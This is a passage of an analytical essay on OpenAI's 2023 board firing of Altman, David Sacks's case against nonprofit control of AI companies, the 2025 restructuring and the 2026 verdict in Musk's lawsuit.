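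The vote also weakens the case for an EA plot. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes needed to fire Altman. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, and he and D'Angelo supplied the other two votes. Obsolete pointed out that half of the people who fired Altman held senior posts at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. EA had also been represented on the board for years while Altman kept his job. Karnofsky had been a director years earlier, and McCauley had joined in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice.

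But by the same arithmetic, the EA-linked directors were essential. Firing Altman took at least four votes, so he would have survived if either of them had voted to keep him. It's hard to imagine the firing going ahead if two venture capitalists had held their seats.

The directors' beliefs probably made them more willing to act, since inaccurate answers about safety checks matter more to a director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. This is consistent with the denials, because the directors could have found Altman's conduct intolerable without having a specific dispute with him about safety.

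EA had also caused conflict inside OpenAI before the firing. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the fears about the movement centred on Toner, who had praised Anthropic's safety practices in a paper that October. About two days before the firing, executives were reportedly saying in a Slack channel that EA was the real problem and that OpenAI should cut its ties to the movement. Sutskever was in the channel, and the discussion may have persuaded him that Toner's seat was in danger and little time was left, but he had wanted Altman out long before then.

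EA's influence is difficult to separate from the directors' legal duties. Platformer, which thought the directors had got almost everything else wrong, noted that their job was explicitly to put safe AI ahead of money. Khosla thought religious belief shaped how they did that job, but OpenAI's charter required the same priorities of every director, including those with no ties to EA.

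## Sacks's case against nonprofit control of AI companies

Sacks called for an end to OpenAI's nonprofit structure within two days of the firing, well before he explained on *All-In* what he thought was wrong with it. Lichtenberg quoted his X post on the afternoon of Sunday 19 November. In it, Sacks called for Altman's return and a board of founders and investors with "skin in the game". He also wanted OpenAI to turn the nonprofit into a C-corp, the standard American company form, whose shareholders elect the board, and to give Musk shares "for putting in the first $40M+". Sacks wrote that these changes would "undo all the shenanigans".

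A charity can't become an ordinary company that easily. Its assets must serve its charitable purpose, so anyone who takes them over must pay a fair price, and state attorneys general can enforce this in court. Musk's money was also a donation ($38 million according to his lawsuit, the Miami Herald reported). Donors don't own part of the charities they support, so giving Musk shares in return for an old gift would have moved charitable property into private hands. Sacks could hardly have dealt with this in a short post, but the same legal limits later shaped what OpenAI could do.

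### From one failed board to every nonprofit

On *All-In* on 1 December, Sacks said the case for OpenAI's structure was that a board of elders with no money at stake could stop a dangerous AGI, and that the board had failed its first great test. He also thought the theory was wrong, because people without a profit motive pursue other agendas rather than becoming noble. Profit, he argued, aligns people and makes them predictable, as with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed us out of self-interest. He concluded that nonprofit structures would not solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

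That last step conflates two problems. Alignment in the usual sense is a technical problem, and no corporate structure solves it. OpenAI's structure was meant to settle who decides what to do if the technical work falls short, and it could do that well or badly regardless of technical progress.

Sacks also generalised from a single, unusual board. It had six members after several departures, and the four who fired Altman barely checked their evidence and had no plan for the aftermath. A larger or more experienced board might have done better under the same charter. Danish foundations have controlled Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk for decades, and both companies have done well. But those foundations depend on their companies' dividends, and nobody expects them to shut down the main product for the good of humanity, so their example shows only that nonprofit control can coexist with a successful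 business.

Sacks is right that having no financial stake doesn't make directors noble, but this does little to weaken the case for independent directors. We forbid judges to hear cases in which they have a financial interest because this removes one strong reason to decide wrongly, even if it doesn't make them saints. OpenAI's independent directors could have various agendas and still be better placed to halt a lucrative model than people who would lose a fortune by halting it.

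A better argument for Sacks's conclusion is that nobody could hold the directors to account. Shareholders can replace a company's board if it does badly, but OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, and the humanity they were supposed to represent had no vote. Apart from a lawsuit, the only way to correct them was to threaten to withdraw money and labour, as people did that week. A nonprofit board with great power over a technology needs some outside check, and OpenAI's had very little.

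Sacks may also have argued that companies should stick to familiar legal forms. The notes for his appearance on This Week in Startups list a segment on Silicon Valley's "battle-tested standard structure" and why you shouldn't innovate on corporate structure. Calacanis and the entrepreneur Sunny Madra were also on the show, so any of the three could have made the argument. It is sensible up to a point, because founders, investors and courts know from long experience how a fight over a C-corp is likely to end. But these forms became familiar because they serve shareholders, and OpenAI's founders wanted a structure that would sometimes overrule shareholders.

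### Butchers, bakers and AI companies

Smith's example works because the customer can judge the bread and go elsewhere if it's bad. The baker's self-interest therefore does customers some good, but it does much less for other people, such as neighbours breathing the smoke from the oven. The harm that worried OpenAI's founders was like the smoke, because an AI catastrophe would fall mostly on people who had never bought anything from the company.

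Predictable conduct can also be dangerous. If two companies are racing to release a model and each makes more money by going first, we can forecast quite confidently that both will cut corners on testing. Predictability is most useful when someone outside the company can act on the forecast, for example by writing rules that make the dangerous choice unprofitable. Sacks opposed most rules of that kind, and without them we can't do much about the behaviour we foresee.

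Adam Smith does offer Sacks some support on the make-up of boards. In *The Wealth of Nations*, he doubted that the directors of joint-stock companies would watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. Sacks's demand for "skin in the game" is a remedy for that problem, and it's a reasonable rule for most startups.

Sacks's argument fits the OpenAI case badly. Sutskever was a founder with a very large stake in the company, which is roughly what Sacks wanted in a director, yet he did more than anyone to bring about the firing. Directors with money at stake would probably have left Altman in place, as Sacks wanted. They would also have been slower to stop a dangerous but profitable product, which was the board's job.

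### The money that helped defeat the board

The week of the firing tested the profit motive as well as the nonprofit. Staff were waiting for the secondary sale, and the investors pressing for Altman's return had large sums at risk. Sacks would call their conduct quite predictable, but it was also what OpenAI's founders had feared when they put a nonprofit in control. The charter gave the directors final authority over people with a financial interest, and within five days those people had helped overrule them.

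Staff may have had reasons other than money to sign the letter. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) noted in *I’m on the Newsroom Robots podcast, with thoughts on the OpenAI board* that some 700 people who were supposedly keeping AI out of corporate hands had threatened to go and build it at Microsoft. He thought this "dents this idea of them as plucky independents who are building for humanity first".

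In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that AI companies can't govern themselves, because no internal arrangement reliably withstands the pressure of profit, and that governments must regulate them. The two former directors agree with Sacks that OpenAI's structure failed when it was needed, but they attribute the failure to profit pressure, while he attributes it to a lack of financial incentives.

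Scholars of nonprofit law have mostly shared the former directors' worry. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, wrote with two colleagues in 2024 that protecting the charity's interests at OpenAI was "likely to be a heroic task" against strong incentives to make money. She later joined the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* to discuss how money distorts purpose.

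The evidence suggests that the directors failed partly because they were inexperienced and partly because staff and investors could always take the company's value elsewhere. OpenAI could fix the first problem by finding better directors, but the second would have defeated them too, only more slowly. A well-explained firing might have held, but a board that wanted to shut down OpenAI's best model would have faced the same threats with even more money behind them.

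### Who would stop a dangerous system

Sacks has never offered a clear replacement for the nonprofit board's power to stop a dangerous system. Under his plan, the directors of a C-corp would decide. They could halt a model that might ruin the company, for example by exposing it to lawsuits, and courts give directors a lot of room in such decisions. But the directors would owe their duty to the shareholders. When a model is very profitable for shareholders and risky mainly for everyone else, it is hard to see which director would be responsible for stopping it.

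His later statements suggest he would rely on competition. In *David Sacks* (2025), an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he promoted open source and attacked what he saw as some AI companies' attempts to capture their regulators. Open models prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, which seems to be the danger he takes most seriously. But they are a poor way to stop a dangerous system, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

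In his argument on *All-In* about profit, Sacks claims neither that the power to stop an AI company is unnecessary nor that any body strong enough to have it would abuse it. Either claim would answer the case for OpenAI's board.

### Altman's control of the nonprofit

Two months before the firing, Sacks thought the nonprofit board was hardly a check on Altman at all. On *All-In* on 29 September 2023 he said that Altman had set up the foundation but "controls that effectively", and that he really owned OpenAI through the "fig leaf" of a charity. (The transcript of *E147* doesn't label its speakers, but a co-host jokes that the man with this theory had worked it out with Peter Thiel, an old PayPal colleague of Sacks's.)

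The theory depends on the caps on investors' returns. Someone who invests when OpenAI is worth $30 billion, with a cap of ten times their money, stops gaining once the company reaches $300 billion. If every investor has a cap like this and OpenAI ends up worth more than a trillion dollars, the investors will all have been paid off, and whoever controls the nonprofit will control everything, because whatever is left belongs to the nonprofit.

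Sacks thought a clever person would do just this to become the first trillionaire. They would pick a world-changing technology, get investors to sell them the most distant profits cheaply, and keep their shares in a charity to protect themselves from public anger. He admitted he was speculating, but called it "informed speculation". One of the others objected that too many lawyers and accountants would have known about such a plan for it to stay secret.

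The firing showed that Sacks was wrong about the law. Altman had one of the board's six votes, and four other directors removed him. Altman's return then made Sacks look partly right, because the directors had the legal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out.

On 1 December, Sacks predicted that Altman would consolidate his control within a few months because the staff were loyal to him, and asked, "why won't he get everything he wants?" He considered it a foregone conclusion that "the board can never fire Sam again", which he said gave Altman "total control".

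The first of these forecasts was largely accurate. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors. By late that year it had nine members, seven of them appointed in the previous twelve months, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Of the four directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo remained.

Sacks's claim that the board can never fire Altman is harder to judge. Altman was still chief executive in May 2026, two and a half years later, but that is weak evidence because the board may have been happy with him. The directors still have the legal power to fire him. Sacks was probably right that using it has become much harder, since everyone now knows how the 2023 firing turned out.

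On *All-In*, Sacks objected to nonprofit control because the directors had used their power badly, then predicted that they would have no power to use. If he was right, his prediction is hard to reconcile with his objection. A nonprofit's inability to restrain its chief executive is a good reason to look for a stronger restraint, but a C-corp with Altman's backers on the board would have restrained him less.

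### The "piranha" remark

In 2024 Sacks complained that OpenAI had become a "piranha for-profit company", Goldman reported. This looks like a reversal, because a year earlier he had wanted to make it a for-profit company.

The two statements are compatible if Sacks wanted OpenAI to be for-profit but thought the way it went about this cheated its early donors. In his post, he wanted an open conversion, with shares for Musk. In his and Musk's view, OpenAI instead took donations as a charity, used them to get started and then let later investors collect the gains. Sacks's friendship with Musk, the largest of the early donors, may have sharpened his language.

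The "piranha" remark fits less well with what Sacks had said about Adam Smith. If profit aligns people's interests, turning a charity into a business should have made OpenAI better behaved. Yet "piranha" suggests that the profit motive had made it more aggressive. Sacks may have meant only that OpenAI was ruthless towards competitors, but supporters of nonprofit control worry about much the same trait.

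### What OpenAI became

OpenAI came closest to Sacks's plan in December 2024, when it proposed a restructuring that would have taken control away from the nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied that the charity was getting what it was owed. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control and the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation.

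Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had opposed the conversion, said in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin* that the announcement was less of a shift than the press believed and that OpenAI could still be on a "slippery slope". A nonprofit that could appoint and remove directors might have little say over what they did day to day.

The final deal, in October 2025, was somewhat stronger than he had feared. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the public benefit corporation's directors and can replace them. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the foundation legally controls all safety and security decisions, and a four-person committee can block the release of a model. The attorneys general meet OpenAI's staff every quarter. OpenAI must still follow its charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that gets close to AGI first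 and to start helping that rival.

The nonprofit also lost exclusive control of any AGI OpenAI builds, because Microsoft can sell products based on it until 2032. Whitmer called the result "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". When the deal took effect, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation had little independence in practice.

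The committee's power is still an improvement on what the directors had in 2023. Their main power then was to fire the chief executive, which put the whole company at risk. Holding back one model is a much smaller step and less likely to make staff revolt. This should encourage people who think the old board failed because it was badly designed, but it won't reassure those who think financial interests will always prevail, since a single release can now be worth tens of billions of dollars.

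The deal counts against both of Sacks's stronger claims about Altman. Altman didn't get everything he wanted, because OpenAI's leaders had tried to end the nonprofit's control and had to back down. The deal counts even more against the September 2023 theory that Altman really owned OpenAI through the nonprofit. If he did, he had every reason to leave it the distant profits above the caps. But the restructuring removed the caps and left the Foundation with equity worth about $130 billion, by OpenAI's account, or roughly a quarter of the company.

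It also undercuts part of his case against nonprofits. The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI only because it had started as a charity. If it had started as a C-corp, they would have had no charitable assets to protect and much less leverage. In 2023 the directors failed to restrain the company, but its nonprofit form gave public officials a way to do so two years later.

The Foundation itself now has a $130 billion stake in OpenAI, which grows if the company does well, and it can spend the money on good causes. Sacks should approve of that, but stopping a dangerous model would now cost the charity a great deal of money too.

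### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to get much more of the old structure back. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of manipulating him into donating and then attaching a business to the charity. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit. Sacks had proposed almost the opposite remedy on Musk's behalf, which was to abolish the nonprofit and make Musk a shareholder.

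The trial produced evidence that embarrassed both sides. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if it was going to become a benefit corporation months later, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary that year, on condition that he controlled it, and left the board when he didn't get his way. If so, neither side was very attached to the nonprofit once OpenAI needed a lot of money, which gives some support to Sacks's case.

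On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises as a charity, Fortune reported. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also said an appeal would be difficult because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff warned that other companies founded as charities might now copy OpenAI, the Miami Herald reported.

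The verdict therefore did not settle the argument over nonprofit control, and Musk received none of the shares that Sacks thought he deserved. OpenAI, by then valued at $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.
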